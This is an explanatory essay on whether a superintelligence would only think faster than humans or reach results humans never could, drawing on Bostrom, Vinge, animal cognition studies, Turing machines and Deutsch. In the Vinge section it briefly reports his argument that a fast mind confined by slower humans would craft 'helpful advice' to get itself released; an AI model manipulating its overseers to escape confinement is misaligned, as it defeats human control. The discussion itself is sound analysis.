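# Whether a superintelligence could achieve more than humans ever could, or only the same things faster

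## What it would mean for only speed to differ

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human performance across almost all intellectual tasks. A program that outperforms people only at Go, or only at predicting the shapes of proteins, does not qualify. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains, and later writers take much of their vocabulary from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

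The definition doesn't specify how the system is better. It may only be faster, in which case people would reach all of its results themselves given enough time. Or it may also reach some results that no human effort would, however long or well organised.

### Bostrom's three forms

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces Bostrom's definitions of three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

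Collective superintelligence is less distinct from speed superintelligence than it looks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the forms of superintelligence, observes that a group has to split its task into parts and spend time and effort communicating. Someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching together would find it only a little sooner. A comparably powerful fast mind should therefore do at least as well as the group. Diversity is the exception, since a group brings varied knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could also try different approaches in turn.

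That leaves speed and quality. According to the guide, a quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, and it need not be better or faster at what humans already do. Bostrom argues by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals, and between people who have a particular cognitive capacity and people who lack it. The phrase "in practice" leaves open whether humans could never do these tasks or would just need more time than anyone has.

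Bostrom also separates direct from indirect reach. Direct reach covers the tasks a system can do itself, and it differs among the three forms because each is good at different tasks. Indirect reach also includes what a system can achieve by first building a more capable agent to do the work. Bostrom holds that all three forms have the same indirect reach, since each could eventually create the others. For example, a fast but otherwise human-like mind could spend thousands of subjective years designing a quality superintelligence. This equality holds only if the design problem is within the fast mind's direct reach.

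Even the line between speed and quality is hard to draw. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter examined it in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). Speeding up an agent and its surroundings together changes nothing from the agent's point of view. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation, so its decisions should improve, though perhaps only up to a limit set by the information it has. Some algorithms keep producing better answers for as long as they run, while others reach a point where more computing time stops helping. Much of the question about superintelligence depends on which kind of algorithm human thinking resembles when the problems get very hard.

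### Three claims about reach

An agent's reach is the set of problems it can solve within a given time and with given tools. M(t) is the set of problems the machine solves within time t, and H(t) is the set humanity solves within time t. One might then make three claims.

- The only-speed claim: there is one fixed number k such that H(kt) contains M(t) for every t. Whatever the machine achieves in time t, humans achieve in k times t.
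- The growing-gap claim: humans could in principle solve everything the machine solves, but no fixed k is large enough. The ratio of the times needed grows without limit as problems get harder.
- The out-of-reach claim: the machine solves at least one problem that humans would not solve in any amount of time.

For a given machine, class of problems and set of tools, exactly one of the only-speed, growing-gap and out-of-reach claims is true. The only-speed claim is about efficiency. If it is true, people could match the machine by working enough extra hours. The other two claims are about depth, also called profundity, which is the ability to solve problems that a less able solver would not solve even with extra time. Under the growing-gap claim, people would need more time than anyone could supply, while under the out-of-reach claim, no amount of time would be enough.

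Taken literally, Bostrom's definition of a speed superintelligence requires the machine to be able to do everything humans can. It does not imply the only-speed claim, which is that humans could do everything the machine can, given enough time.

Now suppose a problem of difficulty n takes the machine n seconds and humans 2^n seconds. A lock with n two-position switches is an example. If people learn only whether the whole combination is right, and can try one setting per second, in the worst case they must try every setting. A machine that can detect whether each switch is in the right position can set them one at a time.

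| n | Machine | Humans | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | about 100 |
| 20 | 20 seconds | 12 days | about 52,000 |
| 30 | 30 seconds | 34 years | about 36 million |
| 60 | 60 seconds | about 36 billion years | about 19 million billion |

One patient person could finish within a working life at n = 30, but would need more than twice the present age of the universe at n = 60. The speed factor that fits n = 30 is too small at n = 60 by a factor of more than 500 million, and any k, however large, is too small for a somewhat longer lock. A person could still open any of these locks in principle, because the list of settings is finite and working through all of it would open the lock. So the growing-gap claim is true of this case and the other two claims are false.

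A deadline blurs the distinction between doing the same things faster and doing more. In a hundred years, the people in the example can be sure of opening a lock with 31 switches, and each doubling of their speed adds one more switch. Within that time, a lock with 60 switches is as closed to them as one that no procedure could open. In *why do people think humans are stupid*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous contributor DragonGod allowed that an AI might do in a reasonable time what would take human mathematicians centuries, but doubted that it would solve anything humans would never solve. DragonGod therefore disputed only the out-of-reach claim. One reply was that quantity has a quality of its own, and the lock example supports this. Another was that the question has no practical importance for the risks of AI. That is fair if the concern is who would win a conflict,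 but less so if it is what a superintelligence could discover.

Only a trend can be evidence on the growing-gap claim, because any finite list of problems that both sides have solved has a largest ratio, and a k of that size covers the whole list. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) looked for such a trend by fitting the formula "machine effort = a × (human time)^b" to 3,840 attempts by AI models at 50 problems from Project Euler, an online collection of problems that require both mathematics and programming. An exponent b of exactly 1 would mean a fixed speed factor, while a b below 1 would mean that the machine's relative advantage grows with difficulty. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested that machines are quick on short problems but that their search time grows faster than a mathematician's, which would put b above 1.

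The exponent was below 1 for 20 of the 25 model configurations, and 0.644 for GPT-5.4, one of the strongest models in the data. At that exponent, a problem that takes people ten times as long takes the model only about 4.4 times as much effort. If the trend held over a thousandfold increase in human time, the model's relative advantage would grow about twelvefold, which is very little compared with the lock example.

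There are several reasons not to rely heavily on the figure. Holmes and Schmitt measured effort in tokens, the chunks of text that a model generates, rather than in seconds. They excluded problems on which a model failed more than half the time, which removed the hardest ones. They also suggest that models may gain mainly on the programming half of each problem, and that needless checking on easy problems may flatten the slope. Almost all the problems took the fastest human solvers less than about four hours, so the trend is weak evidence about work that takes years. And because people had solved every problem in the set, the data cannot be evidence for or against the out-of-reach claim.

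### What people may use

All three claims depend on what the humans have to work with. People can do very little long arithmetic in their heads, much more with pencil and paper, and more still with a computer. In the lock example, a computer that tries a billion settings per second cuts the time for n = 60 from about 36 billion years to about 36 years. But at n = 90 the same computer would need about 39 billion years, while the listening machine would need a minute and a half. A faster tool of the same kind raises the number of switches people can handle by a fixed amount, and only a better method removes the limit. If someone told the people about listening for each switch and gave them the means to do it, they too would finish in n seconds.

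The most powerful tool people might use is AI itself. If humans may build the superintelligence and then give it the problem, they can solve anything it can. If building it takes time T, a problem that the machine solves in time t takes humans T + t, and the ratio of the two times approaches 1 as t grows. This is indirect reach again, with humanity as the agent that does the building. Counting it makes humans and the machine equal by definition in what they can achieve, so it doesn't show what people could do by their own thinking.

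*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, defines superintelligence relative to human performance. It notes that better technology, education and textbooks make people more capable, so the threshold keeps moving. In the extreme case, people could always match a superintelligence by inventing one. The report therefore compares the machine with large, well-coordinated groups of experts who have the tools of 2010. The year is somewhat arbitrary, but some such date is necessary, because the claim that humans "could have done it" is not definite until it specifies which tools they would have had.

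The choice of which tools humans may use can reverse the answer. People who would never obtain a result with 2010 software may obtain it with an AI assistant that suggests the one missing idea. Whether to count that as a human achievement is partly a matter of convention, but the more of the thinking the assistant does, the less the comparison measures human ability.

### Kelly's objection

The argument so far assumes that human and machine ability can be compared. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, denies this in his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argues that intelligence is a bundle of many kinds of cognition rather than a single dimension like loudness, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. A squirrel remembers the exact places of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, and a calculator far outperforms people at arithmetic. Nobody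 can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla on a single scale of intelligence, and Kelly expects future machines to be just as hard to rank, because they will be different from people without being above them.

Recent work gives the premise some support. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against linear models of intelligence and expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) describe intelligence as "high-dimensional and relational" and expect its growth to be plural and social rather than to end in a single enormous mind.

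The AI researcher Stuart Russell answered Kelly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He pointed out that a machine could exceed humans on every relevant dimension, which would make it smarter even by Kelly's strict standard. But Russell does not think his case depends on this. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, but that does not protect chimpanzees from humans.

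Russell's reply shows that a many-sided advantage can still be decisive. For the question of speed, a simpler reply is that we can compare reach without any scale. M(t) and H(t) are sets of problems, so we can go through the problems and check who solves each, without deciding whether a squirrel outranks a calculator. The out-of-reach claim needs only one problem that the machine solves and humans never would, so it could be true of a machine that fails at things any child can do.

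Kelly concedes something close to this. He expects people to invent new kinds of mind to solve problems that "our intelligence alone cannot", and he objects only to calling such minds smarter. In terms of reach, he has granted that unaided humans lack depth on those problems. His objection still gives a reason to be careful about which problems count. As Kelly says, no brain could memorise every word on six billion web pages, but a machine's advantage there is uninteresting, and it disappears once people may use a search engine.

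Kelly also asks why humans might not already be at or near the maximum of intelligence, since no physical quantity is infinite. But a finite maximum could still be far above the human level. Hutter could not rule out that humans are already near the maximum, but he doubted it and knew of no good argument for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect machines to gain in both speed and quality of thought. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates the gain in speed. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if a machine needed a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person and complete a century of human thought in under four days. This estimate excludes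 any improvement in the quality of the machine's thinking, for which they offer no comparable figure. They add that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions might be enough for a decisive advantage.

In the lock example, working 10,000 times faster would let people open a lock with 44 switches in a century, instead of 31. A lock with 60 switches would still take them more than three million years. If hard problems in science are anything like the lock, most of a superintelligence's advantage over humanity would have to come from the quality of its thinking. The speedup also applies only to time spent thinking. Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back, and he points out that no amount of reading will reveal how cells age without new experiments. Genewein and colleagues likewise count the pace of physical processes among the limits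 on any superintelligence. A superintelligence would still need five years to answer a question that requires a five-year trial nobody can simulate.

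## A dog's mind run at high speed

Running a mind faster lets it finish sooner whatever it could have finished anyway. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked whether greater speed could do anything more. He invited readers to imagine running a dog's mind at very high speed: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up ..." He gave no answer, but he clearly expected readers to say no.

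### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge introduced the dog example while discussing whether a superhuman machine could be confined. Some writers hoped that people could lock up such a machine and still use its results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that within some years of their own time, they would surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Vinge called a mind whose only advantage is speed "weakly superhuman", an early version of what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence.

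Strong superhumanity would require more than speeding up a human-equivalent mind. It corresponds roughly to quality superintelligence. Vinge found it hard to say what such a mind would be like, and he thought most speculation about superintelligence described the weak kind.

He also doubted that a weakly superhuman mind would keep gaining from its speed. He expected it to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of its own time at a millionfold speed. In a later passage on immortality, he wrote that a mind whose capacity never grows would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. If that is right, a single human mind would eventually stop making progress even with unlimited time.

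At a million times normal speed, a thousand years of dog life would take under nine hours. The thought experiment speeds up the dog's mind without rewiring it. Vinge added in an aside that a cleverly rewired dog mind, run at the same speed, might produce something different.

### The argument from other species

The dog is the first step in an argument about machines:

1. Humans differ from dogs in more than speed. Humans reach some insights that a dog would not reach in any amount of time.
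2. Nothing suggests that humans are at the top of the range of possible minds.
3. So there may be minds that differ from ours as ours differ from a dog's, and people would never reach some of their results.

If a machine could have such a mind, the out-of-reach claim would be true of it. The dog is worse off than the people with the lock, who can open it slowly by trying every setting. A dog presumably cannot work through a list of settings, so extra time does not give it even that method.

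Hutter extends the comparison to worms, arguing that dogs are more intelligent than worms and not just faster, as humans are compared with dogs, even though we cannot say exactly what the difference is. The candidates he mentions are the capacity to produce technology, large-scale changes to the environment, consciousness and domination over other species. He extrapolates that machines or altered humans could plausibly do better than we do in more environments and on more problems. This conclusion is weaker than step 3, because it would also hold if only the growing-gap claim were true.

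### Neurons in human and animal brains

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009) argues in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain on a larger scale, rather than a unique kind of organ. If she is right, the second step is easier to defend. Her group dissolves brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counts the nuclei in samples of it. They counted 86 billion neurons in the human brain, compared with the roughly 93 billion expected from how neuron number scales with brain size in other primates.

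The table gives her figures for humans alongside those for other species. The dog figures come from *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues, 2017), a study of two dogs, and the elephant figures come from *The elephant brain in numbers*. The cortex is the folded outer part of the brain.

| Species | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
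|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion (predicted) | 8 billion (estimated) |
| Dog | 2.3 billion | 0.5 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

Humans therefore have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees and nearly forty times as many as dogs. However, the chimpanzee total is a prediction from the primate scaling rules, and the well-known human total is uncertain. The mathematician Alain Goriely points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) that the human total is based on four male brains, and that a second laboratory using the same method on five female brains found an average of only 67 billion. He puts the defensible range at 61 to 99 billion. Across that range, humans have between two and four times the predicted chimpanzee number.

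Minds can't be ranked by their total number of neurons, as the elephant shows, because most of its neurons are outside the cortex. Even the number of neurons in the cortex is only a rough guide to ability.

The counts do support the idea that the human brain stopped growing for reasons unrelated to any ceiling on intelligence. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day. By that estimate, the human brain uses about 516 kilocalories a day, a quarter of the body's energy, and she suggests that our ancestors could get enough energy for it only once they cooked their food. We can't infer from a limit set by diet how capable a brain could be with a better supply of energy.

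### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

Tests of what each species can do are more direct evidence than neuron counts. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The researchers chose children of that age because they could walk and talk but had not yet learned to read or calculate. The physical tasks covered space, quantities and causes. The social tasks covered learning from others, communication and understanding what others see or intend.

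If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar margin on both kinds of task. They did not.

| Percentage of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Judging amounts after an addition | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
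| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution after watching it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. Much of that lead comes from copying, which was tested in only three trials per participant but makes up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead falls from 38 percentage points to about 20.

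Herrmann and colleagues also suggest another reading of their results. The children did better on the causal tasks that required a judgement before acting, so humans might be especially good at grasping hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half and had most of their development ahead of them, so a tie at that age does not show that adult humans without schooling would still tie with chimpanzees.

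Other species make the scores harder to interpret. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons. The monkeys' results were largely comparable to the apes', despite their much smaller brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found a similar match in birds. Either brain size matters less than the neuron counts suggest, or the tasks are too easy to show what larger brains are for. Dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, according to research that Herrmann and colleagues cite, so skill at reading people is not enough to produce human insights.

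### Culture instead of brainpower

Herrmann and colleagues attribute the human lead to culture. They hypothesise that children have an early, specialised ability to learn from others, and use it to absorb their group's accumulated skills and knowledge, including language, arithmetic and science. They expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills.

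Most importantly, the culture is cumulative. *Chimpanzees' behavioral flexibility, social tolerance, and use of tool-composites* explains that in a cumulative culture, individuals modify what they have learned from others and the population keeps the improvements, a process researchers call ratcheting. Over many generations, this produces technologies that no individual could invent in a lifetime. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, argues in Scientific American's *What Makes Humans Different Than Any Other Species* that too little time has passed since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees for selection on physical traits alone to have produced complex tools, language and mathematics.

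The fossil record gives this view some support. Herculano-Houzel and a colleague estimated from skull sizes that Neanderthals and the earlier species *Homo heidelbergensis* had 76 to 90 billion neurons, which is within the modern range. People with modern brains also lived for most of their history without writing or science, which came after their stock of knowledge had grown.

Still, culture and brainpower are not fully separate explanations, because culture may have selected for the brains that then developed it further. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared two closely related species, Sumatran and Bornean orangutans, under similar zoo conditions. The Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better. That fits the idea that a species with more chances to learn from others also evolves better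 individual problem-solving.

It is also unclear whether the ratchet is unique to humans. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* presents the case that chimpanzees developed their local methods of cracking nuts, extracting honey and catching termites in stages, though researchers have inferred these stages rather than observed them. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* reports that bumblebees can learn from others a behaviour they could not invent on their own. But neither species has culture on anything close to the human scale.

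### What would a faster dog do?

Vinge's dog fails whether individual brainpower or culture produced the human lead, because it has too little brainpower and nobody to learn from. But if culture produced the lead, the comparison is unfair, because Vinge compares the efforts of one solitary animal with a human insight such as calculus, which is the product of a long tradition. A fair comparison would be with a solitary human who lived for a thousand years without ever having a teacher. I would expect that person to get much further than the dog, but probably not to calculus.

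Speeding up a whole society of dogs would not produce mathematics. Dogs have lived together for well over ten thousand years without producing any, and running their minds faster would only have brought them to the same point sooner.

A simple model shows why. Suppose each generation invents ten new techniques and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If it passes on half, the stock levels off at 20 techniques. At 90 percent it levels off at 100, and at 99 percent at 1,000. If nothing is ever lost, the stock grows without limit. Running the society a million times faster gets it to the same limit a million times sooner. Passing on a larger share raises the limit, even if no individual becomes more inventive.

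Whether dogs could ever copy well enough is uncertain. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* sets out two views of where the ratchet comes from, one that it requires special human cognition and the other that it follows from social transmission itself. If the second is right, a society of dogs with some reliable means of passing things on might get further than we would guess. Natural selection could also rewire the dogs over millions of years, but this would be indirect reach, because the thinkers would no longer be dogs.

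The two explanations suggest different advantages a machine could have. If brainpower matters most, a machine with a larger or better-organised mind might have insights that people would not. If culture matters most, the machine starts level with us, since we can both read what people have written, and it would need a better way of accumulating knowledge to get ahead. Vinge suggests one when he predicts that strongly superhuman minds will communicate at much higher bandwidths than speech or writing allow, and will copy and merge parts of themselves. This might be as large a change as language was, or it might only give machines faster access to the same kinds of knowledge.

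However, culture also expanded what humans could achieve, because it gave them results that a lone mind would not get from extra time. The cultural explanation therefore does not support the claim that a superintelligence could only do the same things faster.

### Whether humans crossed a last threshold

The main objection to the argument is that a step like the one from dog to human cannot happen again. On this view, our ancestors crossed a threshold, perhaps with language, beyond which a mind can in principle understand anything that any mind can. The physicist David Deutsch defends a version of this based on the universality of computers. Machines might then be faster than us or have more memory, but their minds would not differ from ours in kind.

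The copying model shows how such a threshold could arise without any sudden change in the animals. When the share of knowledge that each generation passes on rises from 99 to 100 percent, the ceiling disappears, so no society that reaches 100 percent can have a higher ceiling than another. The small beginnings of culture in chimpanzees are therefore compatible with a sharp difference between what they and humans can eventually do.

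But a human culture might accumulate results forever and still miss some that a machine would find, just as the even numbers go on forever without including an odd one. Defenders of the threshold have to show that human thought would eventually reach all of those results, not just that it can continue forever.

There could also be more than one threshold. Herculano-Houzel notes that if great apes follow the same scaling rules as other primates, gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons, and humans about three times as many as gorillas. The second tripling seems to have made far more difference than the first. She suggests that ability may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, or jump when processing reaches certain critical points. Another tripling should matter even more if the growth is exponential, but if ability jumps, nobody knows whether another jump remains.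 Both ideas are speculative, and the number of neurons may not be the relevant quantity.

The dog example refutes the general principle that enough speed makes up for any difference between minds. Anyone who thinks speed would be enough for humans therefore needs a reason that applies to humans and not to dogs. A threshold that only humans have crossed would be such a reason, and more evidence from animals cannot rule it out, because every other species would be below it. David Wolpert's statistical argument from the limits of other species to our own has the same problem. Hutter's series from worms to dogs to humans makes a further step plausible only to someone who does not already believe that the series ends with humans.

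Even a real threshold would defeat only the out-of-reach claim. The growing-gap claim could still be true, as it is of the lock.

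## A person with pencil, paper and unlimited time

The argument that humans have crossed a last threshold often begins with the fact that every current AI model is a program. A person with enough pencil, paper and time can carry out any program by hand, so people could get every result the model gets, only much later.

### Turing machines

In the 1930s, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. The mathematician Alan Turing wanted to define exactly what such a person could work out by following rules. In *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), he described an imaginary machine that works on a paper tape divided into squares. Each square is blank or holds one symbol from a finite list. The machine reads one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules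 specifies what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next.

The following table adds one to a binary number. The machine starts in state A on the rightmost digit.

| State | Symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | left | A |
| A | 0 or blank | 1 | none | stop |

Given 1011, which is eleven, the machine changes the last two digits to 0 and the next one to 1. That leaves 1100, which is twelve. Machines with longer tables can multiply numbers, sort lists or run an AI model. Turing also designed a universal machine, which reads a description of any other machine from its tape and does what that machine would do. Modern computers work the same way, with one device running whatever program is in its memory.

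Turing modelled his machine on a person computing by hand. He argued that a person can tell apart only a finite number of symbols, because an infinite number would include some that were almost identical. A person also takes in only a few symbols at once, and can't see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Turing gave similar reasons for assuming a finite number of states of mind. The symbols in view and the person's state of mind determine what the person does next, so a finite table can list every case.

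The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church arrived at independently, is the general form of this idea. The thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines an effective method as a finite set of exact instructions that gives the result in a finite number of steps, needs no equipment beyond pencil and paper, and demands no insight or ingenuity. Turing thought that arguments for the thesis must ultimately appeal to intuition. Some later logicians have offered proofs, but these depend on unproved assumptions about human calculation.

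Working through an AI model by hand requires only the converse, that a person can carry out any Turing machine's program. This is much easier to establish, because a program is already a list of exact instructions that take no ingenuity to follow. Turing made the same point in 1948, when he wrote that a person who has writing materials and strictly follows the rules is in effect a universal machine.

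The argument assumes that the superintelligence runs on a digital computer. In 1985, Deutsch and the physicist Stephen Wolfram each proposed that a universal computer can simulate any physical system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this claim is different from the Church-Turing thesis and is still open. Theorists have described hypothetical devices that would calculate things no Turing machine can, some by exploiting the effect of gravity on time. If anyone could build a mind that used such a device, a person with pencil and paper could not imitate it, and it might achieve things humans never could. But present AI models run on ordinary chips, and nothing suggests that they need any such physics.

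### Running an AI model by hand

Suppose an AI model needs 10^12 arithmetic steps to produce one token, roughly a word. A person who took ten seconds per step and never stopped would need about 317,000 years, which is about as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

No one person would have to live that long. Turing imagined a worker who does one step at a sitting and then leaves a note explaining how to continue. Since the note and the tape contain everything needed for the next step, a different person could do each one. Many people could also work at once. If eight billion people divided the steps perfectly, they would finish the token in about 21 minutes and an answer of a thousand tokens in about two weeks.

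The work can't be divided perfectly, because models of this kind compute in layers and each layer depends on the results of the one before it. If there are 100 layers, each with 90 rounds of arithmetic that must happen in order, the 9,000 rounds take 25 hours at ten seconds a round, however many people take part. An answer of a thousand tokens would then take nearly three years instead of two weeks. The model would also fill about a billion pages at 500 numbers to a page, since a model that does 10^12 steps per token typically stores about 500 billion numbers, each used in roughly one multiplication and one addition.

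People also make mistakes. If they get one step in a thousand wrong, they will make a billion errors in computing a single token. If nine people did every step independently and the majority answer were accepted each time, the expected errors would fall to about one in every eight tokens. This would take nine times the labour, but with unlimited time they could still get the answer.

Suppose the machine produces 50 tokens a second, which makes it 5 × 10^14 times as fast as one person. This ratio, k, is the same for every problem, because the person and the machine go through the same steps. So if people have the program and unlimited time, the only-speed claim is true, and the growing-gap and out-of-reach claims are false. However, k is so large that one day of the machine's work would take one person about 1.4 trillion years, a hundred times the age of the universe.

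The skill in this example belongs to the program on the paper, and the eight billion workers only supply the labour. They don't need to know what the question was, and few of them would recognise the answer. Replacing them with other people who can follow the rules wouldn't change the answer, but replacing the billion pages with those of a weaker model would make it worse.

The billion pages are the AI model in another form, so people who work through them by hand are running the model, only much more slowly. This shows that people can execute whatever the machine executes, but not that they would have found the program or the answer without the machine.

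### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch makes a stronger claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. Physics Today's review describes the book's theme as the universality of reason and its unlimited ability to solve problems.

Deutsch was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch says this could mean two things. Our brains may be too slow or have too little memory, in which case computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. Or there may be things we could never understand, however much equipment we had. Deutsch thinks the second claim amounts to saying the world is not explicable, which he considers no better than an appeal to the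 supernatural.

In the January 2022 interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why he expects AI to be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch replied that all the limits of our hardware come down to speed and memory, and that people can add both. The technology behind a computer that thinks faster than a brain could also speed up human thinking. He gave a similar answer about specialised hardware. If someone were born without a part of the brain that mathematical insight requires, an artificial device could replace it, because that part works by exchanging electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain and the device could compute the right signals.

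Patel doubted that people could expand the speed and memory of their brains so easily. Even if they could, matching the machine this way would be indirect reach. Deutsch may be right that our descendants need never fall behind, but that would not show what people could achieve with the brains they have now.

Deutsch's argument about hardware also applies to apes. He told Patel that an ape could probably be given a fully human intellect through intricate changes to its neurons, and that its smaller memory would not matter much. On this view, an ape has suitable hardware but lacks the right program. Since apes can't understand quantum theory, suitable hardware alone can't be what makes humans universal explainers. Deutsch's case therefore depends on the claim that the human program, unlike the ape's, can arrive at every explanation.

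Deutsch offers less support for this claim. In the book he allows that there might be intermediate levels of universality, and only tentatively assumes that there are none. Patel challenged him with the example of a cat that opens a door by jumping onto the handle from a countertop, without having seen another cat do it. The cat seems to form a theory and test it. If a cat can have a limited form of creativity, human creativity might be limited too. Deutsch answered that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program that handles new situations without any creativity. But a more capable mind might describe human science in the same way, even if he may be right about cats.

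The comparison with the supernatural is also unconvincing, because something that only a superhuman mind could explain would still have an explanation. People might even have good evidence for that explanation, since they could test the machine's predictions without understanding the theory behind them, which nobody could do for a myth about the gods.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) question whether humans are "truly general" and argue that AI should specialise. Their doubt makes Deutsch's premise seem less obvious but doesn't refute it, since a mind could be specialised in practice and still be able to understand anything eventually.

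If people are universal explainers, the out-of-reach claim is false. The growing-gap claim could still be true, because Deutsch sets no limit on how long an explanation might take to find. In the interview, he made a similar exception for some versions of the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. These versions are so large that people could not solve them within the age of the universe.

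### Following rules without understanding them

A common objection to arguments from universality is that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. A child in kindergarten can copy symbols and learn simple arithmetic, so with enough patience the child could work through a calculation in quantum physics one step at a time. But the child would have no idea what the calculation was for. If a page went missing, the child could not work out what had been on it, and might not notice it was gone.

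In a 1945 design for an electronic computer, Turing described the problems it could solve as ones that clerks could solve "working to fixed rules, and without understanding".

Deutsch's defenders reply that the objection misses his point, because he never claimed that explaining is only rule-following. He does seem to separate the two. According to Siskin's summary of one of his talks, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch holds that an AI program is the opposite of an AGI (a machine with general intelligence), and that AGIs are people. In his view, a program that only does what its makers specified creates no new explanations, however well it performs. The child in the example is just following someone else's explanation.

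The reply answers the objection, but it means Deutsch can no longer rely on the Church-Turing thesis for support. The thesis is about methods that require no insight. If explaining requires more than such methods, then people's ability to execute every program is no evidence that they can understand every explanation.

A defender might answer that insight must be a computation too, because the brain is a physical system that a computer could simulate. That may well be true, but a person can carry out a computation without having the insight it produces. A child who simulated a physicist's brain by hand, for example, would produce the physicist's insights without having any of them.

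Which of the three claims is true depends on what it means to solve a problem. If it means producing the right answer, people who have the program can do everything the machine can, only more slowly. If it means understanding why the answer is right, the hand simulation doesn't show which claim is true. People might need a fixed multiple of the machine's time to understand its results, or a multiple that keeps growing, or they might never understand them.

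Understanding is more than a feeling, and it matters even to someone who only wants answers, because it changes what a person can do next. Someone who understands a proof can fix a wrong line, adapt the proof to a related problem, or see that a much shorter one would do. The workers with the billion pages can do none of this themselves. For each new question, they would have to work through the pages again, which would take years.

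### Aaronson's objection from complexity

Turing's theory ignores how long a computation takes, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that philosophers have been too ready to do the same. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) contrasts reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book. Both tasks are finite, so both are possible in principle. But if each page has 2,000 characters from a set of 30, the number of possible books has more than a million digits. No physical process could read that many books, and Aaronson thinks that the difference between the two tasks has to be treated as a difference in kind.

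Complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. As a rule of thumb, computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps grows like a fixed power of n, such as n², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like the 2^n settings of the lock.

Aaronson uses a lookup table to show how little "possible in principle" means. Any real conversation is finite, and he sets a generous limit of 10^20 bits, so a finite table could list every course a conversation might take and what a particular person would say next in each. A machine that only looked up its replies could talk exactly like that person. The table would be far too large to fit in the observable universe, but size doesn't matter in computability theory.

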